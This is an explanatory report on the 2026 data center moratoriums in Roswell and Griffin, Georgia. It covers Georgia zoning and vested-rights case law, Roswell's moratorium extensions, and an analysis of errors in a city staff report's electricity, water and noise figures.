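# The data center moratoriums in Roswell and Griffin, Georgia, in 2026

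## How Georgia cities control land use, and what a moratorium does

In January 2026, two cities in metropolitan Atlanta stopped taking applications for data centers. On January 12, the council of Roswell, a suburb about 20 miles north of downtown Atlanta, passed an emergency moratorium, a temporary halt on accepting or deciding applications for a land use. It was to last until April 12 while city staff reviewed the zoning code, WSB-TV reported. Griffin, a smaller city about 40 miles south of Atlanta and the seat of Spalding County, passed a 180-day moratorium on January 13 that also covered cryptocurrency mining. *Georgia Moratoria* (2026), a statewide inventory of moratoriums, lists no named project inside either city, so neither council seems to have been responding to a particular proposal.

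### What the cities paused

A data center is a building that houses servers and the power, cooling and backup equipment they need. The term is difficult to use in a zoning code because it covers buildings that differ in floor area by a factor of a hundred or more.

Edge data centers are the smallest kind, and operators place them near their users to shorten the distance data has to travel. The class has no fixed cutoff, but The Current GA (2026), a newsroom on the Georgia coast, reported a permit that gives an idea of the scale, which Savannah accepted for a facility under 25,000 square feet. Savannah's pause does not apply to new data centers below 10 megawatts (MW), or 10 million watts. Colocation centers, whose owners rent space to several organizations for their own servers, can be a single building or a campus. Hyperscale centers, the largest, range from several hundred thousand square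 feet to millions. One proposal in Coweta County, southwest of Atlanta, would put about 4.34 million square feet and 900 MW on 829 acres.

In *Data Center Development from a Water Perspective*, a presentation for Georgia's regional water councils, Johnson and Benoit (2026) say that a data center of about 50 MW is now considered small. They calculate that this much power would supply 32,500 homes, and they add that new proposals can exceed 1,000 MW.

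Artificial intelligence accounts for much of the change, because training and running AI models takes dense banks of processors that use a lot of power. In the 11-county Atlanta region, developers submitted six data center applications for state review from 2020 to 2022, or two a year, and 44 from the start of 2023 through May 2025, or about 18 a year, according to the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* (AJC), in *Data centers to get regional review public notice on key Georgia website* (2025). In March 2026, Johnson and Benoit, who work for the Atlanta Regional Commission, the area's planning agency, ranked metro Atlanta second in North America for data center construction, at 1,891.9 MW. They took the number from the property firm CBRE and linked to its report on the first half of 2025, so it may have been most of a year old by then. They also cautioned that proposed data centers may not be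 built. Still, Georgia Power, the state's largest electric utility, attributes most of its forecast growth in electricity demand to data centers.

### By right, conditional, or not listed

In Georgia, cities and counties decide what can be built where. A city divides its land into districts, such as residential, commercial and industrial, and its zoning code lists the uses allowed in each. Many cities combine the districts, uses and building standards in a single local law called a unified development code (UDC). When a developer submits a plan, the planning department looks up the proposed use in the code and checks whether it is allowed in the district where the land lies.

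If the code allows a use by right, staff check the plans against the written standards and issue the permits without a vote by elected officials. Effingham County, near Savannah, allows data centers by right on land designated for heavy industry, and OpenAI chose a site there. The company required local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements during the negotiations, so residents learned of the project only when it was announced, as the AJC reported in *Savannah to vote on data center moratorium amid Georgia coast concerns* (2026). Several residents have promised to sue.

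A conditional use, which some Georgia codes call a special use, needs case-by-case approval from elected officials. They can refuse it or attach conditions on matters such as noise or buffers, the planted or walled strips between a use and its neighbors. Social Circle, a small city east of Atlanta, now requires this approval even in its industrial zones. Georgia's courts expect the code to set standards that an applicant can read in advance, not just to say that the council must approve. In *Carson v. Brown* (2023), the Georgia Court of Appeals cited a line of older cases, several about landfills, in which landowners won because the local law set no ascertainable limits on officials' discretion. If a code lacks such limits, a judge can order officials to grant the permit.

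The outcome is hardest to predict when the code does not mention a use. Some codes prohibit whatever they do not list. Others let the planning director match a new use to the nearest listed one, and a developer will argue that a data center is a kind of warehouse or office. Public planners have also disagreed about how to classify data centers. Rusty Haywood, a deputy commissioner at the Georgia Department of Community Affairs, told The Current GA for *Georgia board approves new review process for large data centers* (2025) that some regional commissions had processed them as industrial, some as commercial, and some not at all. Griffin was in this position in January 2026 because its UDC did not specifically allow data centers or crypto mining.

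A city can close such a gap with a text amendment, which changes the wording of the code for every property it covers. A rezoning, by contrast, moves one property into a different district. DeKalb County's draft *Data Center Text Amendment* divides data centers into five categories by size and energy needs, allowing some outright and requiring a special permit for others. Drafting such an amendment takes months, and in the meantime the old code governs anything a developer files.

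### The state's advisory review

The state has one procedure for large projects, the review of a Development of Regional Impact (DRI). The Department of Community Affairs paused it for data centers in June 2025 because its rules had no category for them, and restored it with new rules that took effect on December 15, four weeks before Roswell's vote. In the Atlanta region, which includes Roswell, the review covers data centers of more than 300,000 square feet or more than 200 acres, with a floor-area threshold of 500,000 square feet in rural parts, according to the department's *Developments of Regional Impact* (2025). Griffin's county, Spalding, does not belong to the Atlanta Regional Commission, so the threshold there is 500,000 square feet, as it is elsewhere in Georgia.

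The city starts the process by asking its regional commission for a meeting, normally held within ten days. If the commission finds that the project qualifies, the developer files an information form, including estimates of water and electricity use, and neighboring governments and state agencies get 15 days to comment. The commission then sends the city a report. Until then, the city may hold hearings and study the plans, but it may not approve anything.

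The city can then do as it likes, because the report is "purely advisory." Haywood said explicitly that neither his board nor the commissions take a position for or against a project. The review is valuable because it publicizes projects, particularly by-right ones, since the rules apply to requests for building permits as well as to rezonings. However, a building just under 300,000 square feet on an ordinary site would escape review, even though it would draw about 60 MW if it used as much power per square foot as the Coweta County proposal. That is enough for some 40,000 homes by Johnson and Benoit's measure.

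### What stops and what carries on

A moratorium leaves the zoning map unchanged and bars city staff from handling certain requests. Milton, which borders Roswell, passed a 30-day moratorium in June 2026. The City of Milton's *Council enacts 30-day moratorium on data center-related applications* (2026) lists what it froze: rezonings, land disturbance permits, building permits, special or conditional use permits, business licenses and certificates of occupancy. A freeze on rezonings alone would not stop a developer who already owns suitably zoned land and needs only a building permit.

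A moratorium can be limited to large projects. The *Savannah data center moratorium ordinance*, which the city council passed unanimously in late August 2026, bars staff from accepting, processing or approving applications for data centers of 10 MW or more. It also covers the conversion of any warehouse or industrial building of 200,000 square feet or more into a data center, regardless of power draw. Existing data centers can continue operating and carry out maintenance. Pending applications are on hold but keep their filing dates.

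The filing date matters because of vested rights. A vested right is a landowner's legal claim to have a project judged under the rules in force before a change. Georgia's courts recognize four ways to gain one, which the Court of Appeals set out in *Carson*. The landowner must have relied on:

- a permit already issued;
- the law as it stood when the landowner properly filed a permit application;
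- development plans that officials approved, formally or informally; or
- official assurances that a building permit would probably issue.

E. Howard Carson Jr. tried several of these and failed. In the spring of 2016, Carson bought land in Forsyth County after the planning director confirmed that the code allowed lots of 9,000 square feet. Carson then began arranging sewer easements. In August the county declared an emergency moratorium on lots that small, and on September 1 it extended the moratorium. Carson applied six days later, and staff returned the application. The Supreme Court of Georgia held that the director's confirmation was not an assurance that a permit would issue, so buying land in reliance on it did not protect Carson's plan. The Court of Appeals then held that the work on easements gave Carson, at most, a right to have the easement request judged under the old rules.

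Savannah's ordinance is stricter than the courts' list. For new construction, it exempts only developers who hold a building permit, have spent substantial sums in reliance on it, and file a claim within 30 days. It is doubtful that these limits would hold up in court. The Court of Appeals said in *Carson* that vested rights come from the state constitution and case law, and that a local board has no discretion to deny them when they exist under the law. An applicant who filed a complete application before the ordinance took effect would have a good argument for review under the old code, and the preserved filing date would help prove it.

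In one such dispute in DeKalb County, the developer Shadowbox (2026) appealed to the county's zoning board on June 25, 2026, after the planning department refused to process its application because of the moratorium. Shadowbox argues that it acquired its right to build before the county enacted the pause on July 8, 2025. A committee version of the Georgia General Assembly's *HB 1442* would have widened the protection by exempting any property for which a local government had given good-faith written approval of an identified development. The bill died on April 2, 2026, according to BillTrack50's *GA HB1442* (2026).

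### The legal footing

A Georgia city draws on more than one power when it declares a moratorium. Savannah invoked home rule, the zoning power and the police power. The state constitution grants the first two. Home rule lets a city pass ordinances about its own affairs where state law has not already provided for them, and the police power lets it make reasonable regulations for public health, safety and welfare.

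The Zoning Procedures Law (Official Code of Georgia Annotated, or O.C.G.A., 36-66) controls how local governments use their zoning power. A local government must hold a public hearing before it makes a "zoning decision," and it must advertise the hearing in a local newspaper 15 to 45 days ahead. Zoning decisions include adopting a zoning ordinance, amending its text, rezoning a property and granting a special use permit.

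Advertising a moratorium before it takes effect gives developers at least two weeks to file applications, and a proper filing can create a vested right. Cities therefore prefer to impose the moratorium first and advertise it later, and they think they can because of a Roswell case about billboards.

In November 1999 a trial court struck down Roswell's sign ordinance as unconstitutional. The council responded with a moratorium on applications for signs larger than 128 square feet or taller than 12 feet, to expire by January 1, 2000, while it wrote new rules. During that month Outdoor Systems, a billboard company, applied to build signs at four locations. When the city did not issue the permits, the company asked a court to order it to do so. The trial court agreed, ruling that the moratorium was void because Roswell had not given the notice that the Zoning Procedures Law requires.

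The Supreme Court of Georgia reversed in *City of Roswell v. Outdoor Systems, Inc.* (2001). The law defines a zoning decision as a "final legislative action," and Chief Justice Fletcher's opinion held that the moratorium was not one. It lasted about a month, covered only signs above a certain size, and responded to a court order that had left the city without valid rules. The court therefore considered it a "reasonable interim action," exempt from the notice and hearing requirements. The court added that a hearing on the moratorium would have given the public little to discuss, unlike the hearing Roswell held on December 20 about the proposed new rules.

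Two justices rejected the majority's reasoning. Justice Benham agreed with the result but accused the majority of inventing an exemption not in the statute. Benham reasoned that the moratorium was not zoning because it applied to the whole city without distinguishing between districts. Justice Carley dissented, arguing that the pause was final enough for a company that had lost its right to build under the existing ordinance.

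It is debatable how far the Roswell billboard case supports the 2026 moratoriums. Roswell's first data center pause was three times as long as its billboard pause, and Griffin's was six times as long. Neither city was responding to a court order. But both pauses were temporary and covered only a narrow class of use, and a code with no rules for data centers leaves a gap similar to the one Roswell faced in 1999. Benham's theory would cover a citywide pause of any length, but no other justice joined it. Savannah cited the Roswell case as authority for its moratorium but advertised and held a public hearing anyway.

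It also cited *Carson*, which gives stronger support to a city that holds the hearing. Forsyth County declared its first moratorium in August 2016 as an emergency measure, and the trial court found it invalid. The county extended the moratorium on September 1, after a properly advertised hearing. The Court of Appeals held that the extension was valid independently of the original and bound Carson, and it did not decide whether the emergency measure was valid. A city that rushes its first moratorium can therefore fix the problem by extending it after a proper hearing, though applications filed before the extension may still be exempt.

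### Moratoriums that failed

Georgia's courts have struck down moratoriums, mostly for reasons other than length. In the Supreme Court of Georgia case *Davidson Mineral Properties, Inc. v. Monroe County* (1987), the county had banned all commercial development "until further order," except with the commissioners' express permission. The board denied only one of the 24 building permit applications it received before Davidson's. Then Davidson applied to open a quarry, neighbors objected, and the board refused. The county claimed the ban was a pause, but the court found it was a permit system without standards, declared it void, and let the quarry go ahead. A city that wants to allow exceptions during a moratorium therefore has to write down the criteria, and Savannah did so at length, citing *Davidson*.

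State law also limits home rule. In *Cobb County et al. v. Georgia Transmission Corporation*, decided in March 2003, the Supreme Court of Georgia struck down a seven-and-a-half-month pause on high-voltage power lines. The court had just voided a three-year pause in Rabun County because it infringed the company's power under state law to acquire land for its lines, and the court treated the shorter pause as different only in degree. Data center developers do not normally have that power, but a city that tried to pause the substations and transmission lines serving a data center would face the same objection. That may be why Savannah's ordinance disclaims any regulation of electric power.

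Permanent rules can fail on procedure, as they did in Jones County, in central Georgia. On September 16, 2025, its commissioners amended the zoning rules to confine data centers to certain commercial properties and to ban cryptocurrency facilities. A developer then proposed rezoning more than 600 acres of farmland for a data center, but withdrew after local opposition. In early November the commissioners rescinded all the amendments because the county had not advertised them far enough in advance, as GPB (Georgia Public Broadcasting) reported in *Jones County rescinds zoning ordinances around data centers due legal issues* (2025). Commissioner Sam Kitchens warned that developers could sue to have them thrown out. The county then turned to a 90-day moratorium.

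*Zoning Cases*, a digest of Georgia precedents, describes a ruling that struck down a county's zoning ordinance for procedural defects and left the landowner free of all zoning restrictions. Losing an amendment would presumably do less damage, since the older text would come back into force, but Jones County had set out to replace that text. On their second attempt, the commissioners adopted a new ordinance on January 16, 2026, by a vote of 5 to 0. *Jones County residents file lawsuit challenging M-2 data center ordinance* (41NBC, 2026) reports that residents have since sued to void it, alleging that the county again violated the Zoning Procedures Law and that the hearings were shams. The first time, the threat of a challenge came from developers, who can use the same law.

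### How long a pause may last

It is unclear how often a Georgia city may renew a moratorium. Georgia's Supreme Court approved a one-month moratorium in Roswell in 2001 without setting a maximum length, though it contrasted that brief ban with a case in which a Minnesota court voided a prolonged hold on a building permit. The extension in *Carson* ran for 97 days, and nobody challenged its length. The parties disputed whether the county had passed one moratorium or several, the question that matters most for renewals, but the court found it unnecessary to answer.

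Local governments have gone well beyond what these rulings settle. Thomas County, on the Florida line, adopted a twelve-month moratorium. Decatur County, also in the southwest, set no end date. The order in *Davidson* was also open-ended, although the lack of standards decided that case. By June, when the law firm Thompson Hine published its survey *Freeze, Study, Regulate, Repeat*, DeKalb County had extended its 2025 pause to September 30, 2026. Savannah set a tighter limit of 155 days, with one extension of up to 60 days if the study is unfinished.

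Two bills in the Georgia General Assembly's 2026 session would have limited how long a city's zoning moratorium could last, *Senate Bill 611* to 90 days and *House Bill 1315* to 180. Both would have barred a city from reimposing the same type of moratorium within a year and let landowners sue for losses if one exceeded the limit. The Senate bill also required 45 days' public notice and the House bill 30, except in emergencies, which would have made a sudden freeze like Roswell's very hard to defend. Griffin's 180-day moratorium would have exceeded the Senate bill's limit and just met the House bill's. Neither bill passed before the session ended on April 2. That session closed a two-year cycle, as the Georgia Courts' *2026 Enacted Legislation* (2026) explains, so supporters would have to introduce new bills in 2027.

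## Roswell's emergency moratorium and its extensions

Roswell's council imposed the data center moratorium on January 12, 2026, the evening its new members took office. Mayor Mary Robichaux and three of the six councilmembers, Jennifer Phillippi, Eren Brumley and Chris Zack, were sworn in, according to *Mayor and Council Regular Meeting* (2026), a summary of the city's minutes. The council then elected Sarah Beeson mayor pro tem for the year and approved some routine business. Beeson next moved to adopt the moratorium, Resolution 2026-01-01. Allen Sells seconded the motion, and it passed unanimously.

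The change of council doesn't explain the pause on its own, although Hoodline's *Roswell Doubles Down on Data Center Freeze as City Pumps the Brakes* (2026), an AI-assisted news report, credits the moratorium to a newly sworn-in mayor and council. Beeson and Sells were both continuing members, and someone had presumably drafted the resolution before the newcomers took their seats.

### What the resolution did, and why

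WSB-TV reported that the resolution imposed a "temporary emergency moratorium" under which the city would not accept or approve applications for new data centers until April 12. The moratorium applied to data centers of every size, unlike Savannah's later pause, and the UDC did not define a data center. A company that wanted a large server room in its offices could have had trouble telling whether it had to wait. Staff later drafted rules that address this by putting accessory data centers in a separate category.

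City officials wanted time to consider zoning and land-use regulations, possibly including rules on environmental effects and heavy utility use, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Roswell approves temporary moratorium on new data centers* (2026). Those concerns were no more pressing on January 12 than a month earlier, so "emergency" probably described how fast the council wanted to act, which left developers no time to file applications first.

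No developer is known to have had an application pending with the city. That made the pause easier to impose, since a city without applicants has few vested rights to resolve. It also means the council acted on what it expected to happen.

Roswell had some reason to expect applications. WSB Radio cited a University of Georgia report that counted more than 60 data centers operating in the state and 35 under construction, with plans for nearly 250 more. WSB-TV named six other local governments in the wider region that had passed moratoriums, including Atlanta. Developers turned away from those places might have seen a suburb with no data center rules as a good place to try. Roswell's officials did not give this as a reason in the press reports, but it would explain why the city moved so quickly with no known proposal.

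In the WSB Radio report, a resident named Wood called a data center's use of land "a misappropriation of resources in terms of land use." City staff made a similar argument against a housing project in June. They recommended refusing a developer's request to build 62 townhomes on about ten acres at Old Roswell Road, because the city's 2040 Comprehensive Plan treats the area as an employment center. *Planning Commission Regular Meeting*, a summary of the June 16 agenda, describes both that recommendation and the staff's concern that data centers create few permanent jobs. If the city wants to keep such land for employers, a data center is a poor use of it. However, staff also noted that data centers can bring in a lot of property tax, which might make one worth the land.

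Without committing to Wood's view, officials told WSB Radio that the moratorium was meant to give the city time to review the issue and did not necessarily mean new restrictions or a permanent ban.

### Why the city paused a use its code already prohibited

Roswell's UDC already prohibited data centers before the moratorium, because Section 9.1.2.B prohibits uses that the code does not list, and the code did not list data centers. On paper, then, Roswell did not need a moratorium to preserve the status quo while writing regulations, which is the purpose the City of Savannah gives for its own moratorium.

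The UDC listed "computer or data processing" as a type of office use but did not define the term. It probably referred to offices where people work with records on computers, but a developer could have argued that it also covered data centers, because their servers process data.

That argument would have helped a developer most on land where the code allows offices by right. The developer would have applied for a building permit and described the project as a data processing facility. If the planning director had accepted the description, staff would have checked the plans against the rules for offices, which don't normally cover cooling water or backup generators. They could then have issued the permit without a council vote.

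If the director had refused, the developer could have sued, citing the text of the code. The city could reasonably have answered that a very large building with a handful of workers is not what most people mean by an office, but it would have been arguing about a term it had never defined. Because a properly filed application can create a vested right, the developer could also have insisted on a decision under the old wording even if the council changed it the following month.

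The moratorium avoided this dispute because it named data centers explicitly. Staff could turn away a data center application without deciding whether the building might also count as an office.

A resolution was also the fastest tool available, because the council could pass it in one vote. A text amendment to the UDC goes to the Planning Commission and then to the council for more than one reading, and state law requires an advertised public hearing. The amendment that closed the gap followed this slower route. On February 17 the Planning Commission revised and approved a definition of computer or data processing facilities, according to the summary of that month's minutes, also titled *Planning Commission Regular Meeting*. The definition went into section 14.2 of the UDC, which lists defined terms. The council approved it on second reading on March 23, 70 days after imposing the moratorium.

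At the February meeting, the city also withdrew a proposed amendment to its rules on warehouses and distribution. It is unclear whether the amendment was related to data centers, but a developer who could no longer classify a data center as an office might try to classify it as a warehouse.

The moratorium mattered less once the new definition was in place, because data centers would have remained a prohibited use even if the city had let the pause expire in April. It still protected the city in case a court voided the definition, perhaps for the kind of faulty notice that undid Jones County's zoning amendments. The old wording would then presumably have come back, along with the office argument. The moratorium also spared staff from handling applications while they wrote the full set of rules.

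Rather than rely on the prohibition alone, staff drafted an amendment that makes data centers a defined use, with standards for matters such as noise and distance from homes. This would formally loosen the code, because developers who met the conditions could build data centers, which Roswell had prohibited everywhere. But the city would no longer depend on prohibiting data centers by leaving them out of the code, an approach that had already proved to have a gap. Written standards would also give officials firmer grounds for refusing a particular project.

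### Two extensions

News accounts have numbered Roswell's extensions differently. City records show two, which the council granted on March 23 and June 22.

| Council vote | Length granted | New end date | Total length from January 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 12, 2026 | 90 days | April 12 | 90 days |
| March 23, 2026 | 95 days | June 26 | 165 days |
| June 22, 2026 | 90 days | September 20 | 251 days |

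The three periods add up to 275 days, but the moratorium covered only 251 because the city counted each extension from the day of the vote rather than the previous end date. The council voted for the extensions 20 days before the first deadline and four days before the second.

The first extension was for 95 days, according to the summary of the March 23 minutes, *Mayor and Council Regular Meeting* (2026). The council probably chose 95 days because 90 days from March 23 would have ended on June 21, the day before a regular council meeting. The extra five days kept the pause in force until the council could vote again. The summary mentions no dissent on the extension, although the council split 4 to 2 over its code of ethics that evening.

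*Georgia Moratoria*, the statewide inventory, lists Roswell's pause as expired on April 12. The March minutes show that this is wrong. A developer relying on the inventory in May would have wrongly thought Roswell was accepting applications.

By early June, staff had a full draft of the data center rules. At a special session on June 4, the Planning Commission voted unanimously to postpone the draft until June 16, according to *Planning Commission Special Called Meeting*. On June 7, Hoodline reported that staff would ask the mayor and council for more time. The draft was on the commission's agenda again on June 16, ten days before the moratorium was due to end.

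Roswell would probably have needed a second extension even without the Planning Commission's delay. The definition of data processing, a much smaller change, took 34 days to go from the commission's approval to the council's final vote. At that pace, a draft approved on June 4 would not have become law until about July 8, after the moratorium had expired.

*Mayor and Council*, a summary of the agenda for June 22, describes a resolution to extend the moratorium by 90 days, to September 20. The council approved the extension to allow further work on the ordinance, according to Govly's *Roswell City Council* (2026), a summary of the meeting. Public comments focused on traffic safety and the effects of development on the community, and the moratorium does not seem to have been the main topic that night. The council was also considering a new fire station and shops on Woodstock Road.

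In June, more than five months after the first vote, the city was still calling the moratorium an emergency measure. That label is harder to defend for an extension than for the original pause, because the council set the end dates itself and so had time to advertise a hearing before each extension. If it held one, the extension would stand under *Carson* even if the January vote was defective. If it didn't, Roswell would have to rely mainly on its own billboard case, and the 251-day data center moratorium is roughly eight times as long as the pause the court allowed there.

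Overturning the moratorium in court would have left the UDC's prohibition on data centers in place, so after March 23 a developer would also have had to defeat the new definition or persuade the council to change the code. This may partly explain why a long pause carried little legal risk for Roswell. A city whose code allowed data centers by right would be more exposed, because a developer there could get a permit as soon as a court struck down the moratorium.

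With the second extension, Roswell's moratorium was to last longer than the 215 days Savannah later set for its own. The 180-day limit in the failed House bill would have required Roswell's moratorium to end by July 11.

### The moratorium's status after June

The June 22 vote is the last confirmed action on the moratorium, and it set the end date at Sunday, September 20, 2026. It is unclear whether the council then extended the moratorium again, replaced it with the new ordinance, or let it lapse. The regular council meetings in January, March and June fell on the second or fourth Monday of the month. If the council kept to that pattern, its last regular meeting before the deadline was on September 14. Another 90 days from that date would run to December 13, so the moratorium could still be in force in early December.

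If the council let the moratorium lapse without adopting the ordinance, Roswell would accept applications again, but data centers would still not be on the UDC's list of uses. The definition approved in March would hinder a developer who tried to build one as an office. Adopting the ordinance would be a bigger change because it would give developers conditions they could meet.

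## What Roswell's staff found about electricity, water, noise and fire

In April 2026, three months into the moratorium, Roswell's city staff wrote a 27-page report on data centers. It supplied much of the reasoning behind the rules that reached the Planning Commission in June. Its material on noise and fire gives the city good reasons to write specific standards. Its main water figure, however, counts water consumed by power plants, and overstates what an average data center would take from the local supply by a factor of about twelve.

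### Where the evidence came from

Staff reviewed published studies and approached about a dozen organizations. Four answered: Georgia Power, OpenAI, the cloud computing company Amazon Web Services (AWS), and the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade association. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, wrote the AWS reply. Unless an AWS employee checked it, the city can't treat the reply as a statement of what the company would do in Roswell.

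All four respondents have a commercial interest in new data centers, and staff heard from nobody without one. Staff could therefore compare the respondents' answers only with published studies. The answers may still be correct, and Georgia Power knows things about its own grid that staff could not have found in a literature review.

Staff wrongly attributed one of those studies, the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, to the Department of Defense. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory prepared this national study of how much power and water data centers use for the Department of Energy, which a 2020 law required to update an older study.

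Staff also described a site of "one million acres," which would be roughly three times the size of Fulton County, where Roswell lies. They presumably meant one million square feet, or 23 acres. Neither slip affects the findings, but both suggest that nobody checked the report closely. The water section contains a more important error.

### Electricity

Staff equated each megawatt (MW) of data center demand with the electricity use of 746 households, or about 11,700 kilowatt-hours per household per year. Johnson and Benoit's figure of 650 homes per megawatt implies that each home uses more power. By the staff's measure, a 20 MW data center would use as much electricity as 14,920 households. A 50 MW data center would use as much as 37,300 households, which is roughly every household in Roswell, a city of about 93,000 people.

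Both conversions assume that a data center draws its full power all year. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), an update of the Berkeley study, estimates that data centers use only about half the grid capacity they request, because they need a lot of redundancy and must allow for maintenance. On that basis, a megawatt of requested capacity would correspond to about 373 households. The utility still has to plan for the hours of highest demand, so the lower figure is a better guide to a data center's annual consumption than to the equipment needed to serve it.

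The staff report also gave a figure of 97 operational data centers in Georgia, with 6,500 MW of capacity. That figure probably includes unfinished buildings, because the University of Georgia count that WSB Radio cited comes close to 97 only if it includes the 35 data centers still under construction.

The capacity figure also looks too high for data centers already in service. Data centers with 6,500 MW of capacity would use about 57 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kWh) a year at full power and about 28 at half power. Smith and colleagues estimate that U.S. data centers used 192 TWh in 2024. Georgia's share would therefore be about 15% to 30%, which is hard to believe even allowing for growth since then. If the figure is too high, a council has fewer existing data centers to learn from than the staff report implies.

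### Georgia Power's forecasts

The staff report described how quickly Georgia Power had raised its forecasts of growth in electricity demand. In 2022 the company expected demand to grow by 400 MW over seven years. A year later its seven-year forecast was 6,600 MW, and by 2025 it was 8,500 MW.

Electricity demand is growing across the country, but data centers seem to account for a larger share of the growth in Georgia. Georgia Power attributes most of its forecast growth to them, while Smith and colleagues calculate that they will cause about a third of the national increase from 2024 to 2030. Smith and colleagues also expect data centers to use 11.8% of the country's electricity in 2030, up from 4.7% in 2024.

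Forecasts like these are very uncertain. Smith and colleagues' range for 2030 is 9.5% to 15.3%, and their central estimate of 649 TWh is about 50% higher than the 430 TWh that the International Energy Agency projected in early 2025 with a broadly similar method. Much depends on how many AI chips manufacturers ship and how heavily the chips are used. Some recent forecasts of chip shipments in 2030 are as low as half of earlier ones, but the chips have become more powerful and more expensive, so lower shipments haven't meant lower electricity use. If AI servers answering users' requests are used more heavily and draw more power when idle than the central estimate assumes, that alone would raise data centers' total consumption by about 20%.

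A utility must also guess which projects will be built, because a developer comparing several sites may ask about power at each one.

Georgia Power assured the city that serving data centers would not affect its other customers, but this uncertainty applies to that assurance too. A power plant takes decades to pay for itself, so if the company builds plants for data centers that never open or that close early, its shareholders or remaining customers will have to cover the cost. State regulators adopted a billing rule for very large customers to guard against this, but the assurance is still a prediction, and the company earns money from building plants and selling power.

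Roswell has little influence over the outcome, because a 20 MW data center would account for about 0.2% of the 8,500 MW in the 2025 forecast, and a developer that the city turned away might well build elsewhere on Georgia Power's grid. A large data center can also need a new substation and high-voltage lines, which the city would notice more. Georgia's courts have struck down local pauses on transmission lines, so Roswell's best chance to influence where that equipment goes is when it decides whether to allow the data center.

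### The water calculation

Staff used a factor of 1.2 gallons of water per kWh. A 1 MW data center at full power uses 1,000 kWh in an hour, so they calculated that it would need 1,200 gallons an hour. For a 20 MW data center they calculated 24,000 gallons an hour, which they equated with the water use of 1,440 households. This implies that a household uses 400 gallons a day, because 24,000 gallons an hour is 576,000 gallons a day.

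The mistake is in the factor, because 1.2 gallons (4.52 liters) is the Berkeley study's average for the water that power plants consume to generate each kilowatt-hour a data center uses. Most of these plants need water for cooling, and hydroelectric reservoirs lose it by evaporation. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory gives a national average of 0.36 liters, or just under a tenth of a gallon, for the water consumed at the data center itself, mainly for cooling, per kilowatt-hour used by the computing equipment.

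The table below redoes the staff's calculation with different factors, for a data center whose computing equipment draws a constant 20 MW. The laboratory expected the on-site average to rise to 0.45 to 0.48 liters by 2028, and the table uses the higher number. Amazon, whose cloud business answered the city's inquiry, reported an average of 0.15 liters across its data centers for 2024.

| Factor used | Gallons per kWh | Gallons per hour | Gallons per day | Equivalent households |
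|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roswell staff (water consumed at power plants) | 1.2 | 24,000 | 576,000 | 1,440 |
| National on-site average, 2023 | 0.095 | 1,900 | 45,600 | 114 |
| National on-site average, 2028 (projected) | 0.127 | 2,500 | 60,900 | 152 |
| Amazon's reported average, 2024 | 0.040 | 790 | 19,000 | 48 |

If the 20 MW also had to power the cooling and lighting, only about 14 MW would reach the computers at the average efficiency of 2023, and average on-site water use would equal that of about 80 households. The laboratory's national totals for that year were 66 billion liters of on-site water and 176 billion kWh of electricity, and applying that ratio to 20 MW gives about 120 households. A 20 MW data center with average cooling would therefore use about as much local water as 100 households, but as much electricity as nearly 15,000.

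There is a case for counting the water used at power plants. The laboratory argues that a data center's true water use includes both this indirect use and the water used on site. *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026), from ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, treats indirect use as the bigger problem because it is about 12 times as large. If staff meant to report the total, their figure was slightly too low, since adding the on-site average brings it to about 1.3 gallons per kWh.

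But that total can't be compared with what a household draws from the tap, because generating a household's electricity uses water too. The average for all electricity in the United States is 4.35 liters of water per kWh, almost the same as for data centers. The 14,920 households that together use 20 MW therefore account for about 23,000 gallons an hour at power plants, in addition to the water they use at home. If the staff had counted both kinds of water on both sides, the data center's use would have looked much smaller relative to the households'.

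The indirect figure is also a national average, and the laboratory found large differences between regions depending on how they generate power. Some of the water would evaporate from hydroelectric reservoirs even if nobody built another data center. Roswell wouldn't save the rest by refusing a project if it then moved to another town on the same grid.

### What cooling would mean for the local supply

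A data center's on-site water use depends mostly on how it gets rid of heat. In Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's simulations, water-cooled chillers that couldn't take advantage of cool outdoor conditions used the most water. These chillers send heat to cooling towers, where some of the water evaporates. Air-cooled chillers use fans and no water, but they need more electricity. Many hyperscale data centers cool with outside air and evaporate water into it only when the weather requires it, which keeps their annual water use low.

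The laboratory's model assumes that all this equipment runs as designed, though the laboratory says it rarely does. The model's highest estimates are for inefficient data centers in hot, humid climates like Roswell's. A badly run data center there could use considerably more water than the average, but it would have to use about twelve times the average to reach the staff's figure.

The industry often answers worries about water by pointing to newer technology. ITIF says that new cooling systems consume little or no water, and that older methods won't be able to cool hotter chips. The laboratory, however, projects that average on-site water use per kilowatt-hour will rise by 2028, partly because of liquid-cooled systems. These claims can be reconciled because "liquid cooling" describes only how heat leaves the chip. A closed loop can carry that heat to a dry cooler, which loses very little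 water, or to a cooling tower, which evaporates a lot. A developer could therefore promise Roswell closed-loop cooling and still use a lot of water, so the city would need to ask about the equipment outside the building.

Saving water on site can also increase consumption elsewhere. Suppose a data center with average water use switched to a cooling system that used none. If the new system needed extra electricity equal to more than about 8% of what the computers used, power plants would consume more additional water than the data center saved. The break-even point would be higher for a data center that had relied heavily on evaporation. Roswell might reasonably accept an increase in total consumption, since the saving would be in its own supply and the extra water would come from rivers and reservoirs near power plants.

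Roswell runs a water utility that serves part of the city, and Fulton County supplies the rest. For a project on the county's system, the county can issue a capacity letter stating whether it has enough water for it. The difference between 576,000 and 45,600 gallons a day could easily change the county's conclusion. A review based on the staff's figure might reject a data center that the system could supply, or lead the city to demand pipes and pumps that the building would not need.

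The correct average isn't enough for a capacity letter, because a water system has to meet demand on its busiest day. Evaporative cooling uses the most water on hot days, when residents are also watering their lawns. The county would need the developer's estimate of peak use with the cooling equipment the developer intends to install. For a data center too small for the state's DRI review, the capacity letter could be the main check on its water use.

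### Noise

The staff report noted that neighbors have complained about data centers at sound levels of 40 to 59 decibels. Roswell's limits are 70 decibels by day and 60 at night, so those data centers would have complied with them day and night. This is the clearest gap staff found in the city's existing rules.

The decibel scale is logarithmic, so an increase of 10 decibels means ten times the sound intensity, which most people hear as about twice as loud. A data center at the daytime limit would sound roughly twice as loud as the noisiest one in the complaints, and about eight times as loud as the quietest.

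General noise limits have to allow for lawnmowers, traffic and other sounds that come and go. A data center's fans and chillers run all night, and a steady hum can keep people awake at a level they would hardly notice from a passing car. Much of that hum is low-pitched, and sound meters commonly use a setting that gives less weight to low-pitched sound, so a reading can understate what a neighbor hears through a bedroom wall.

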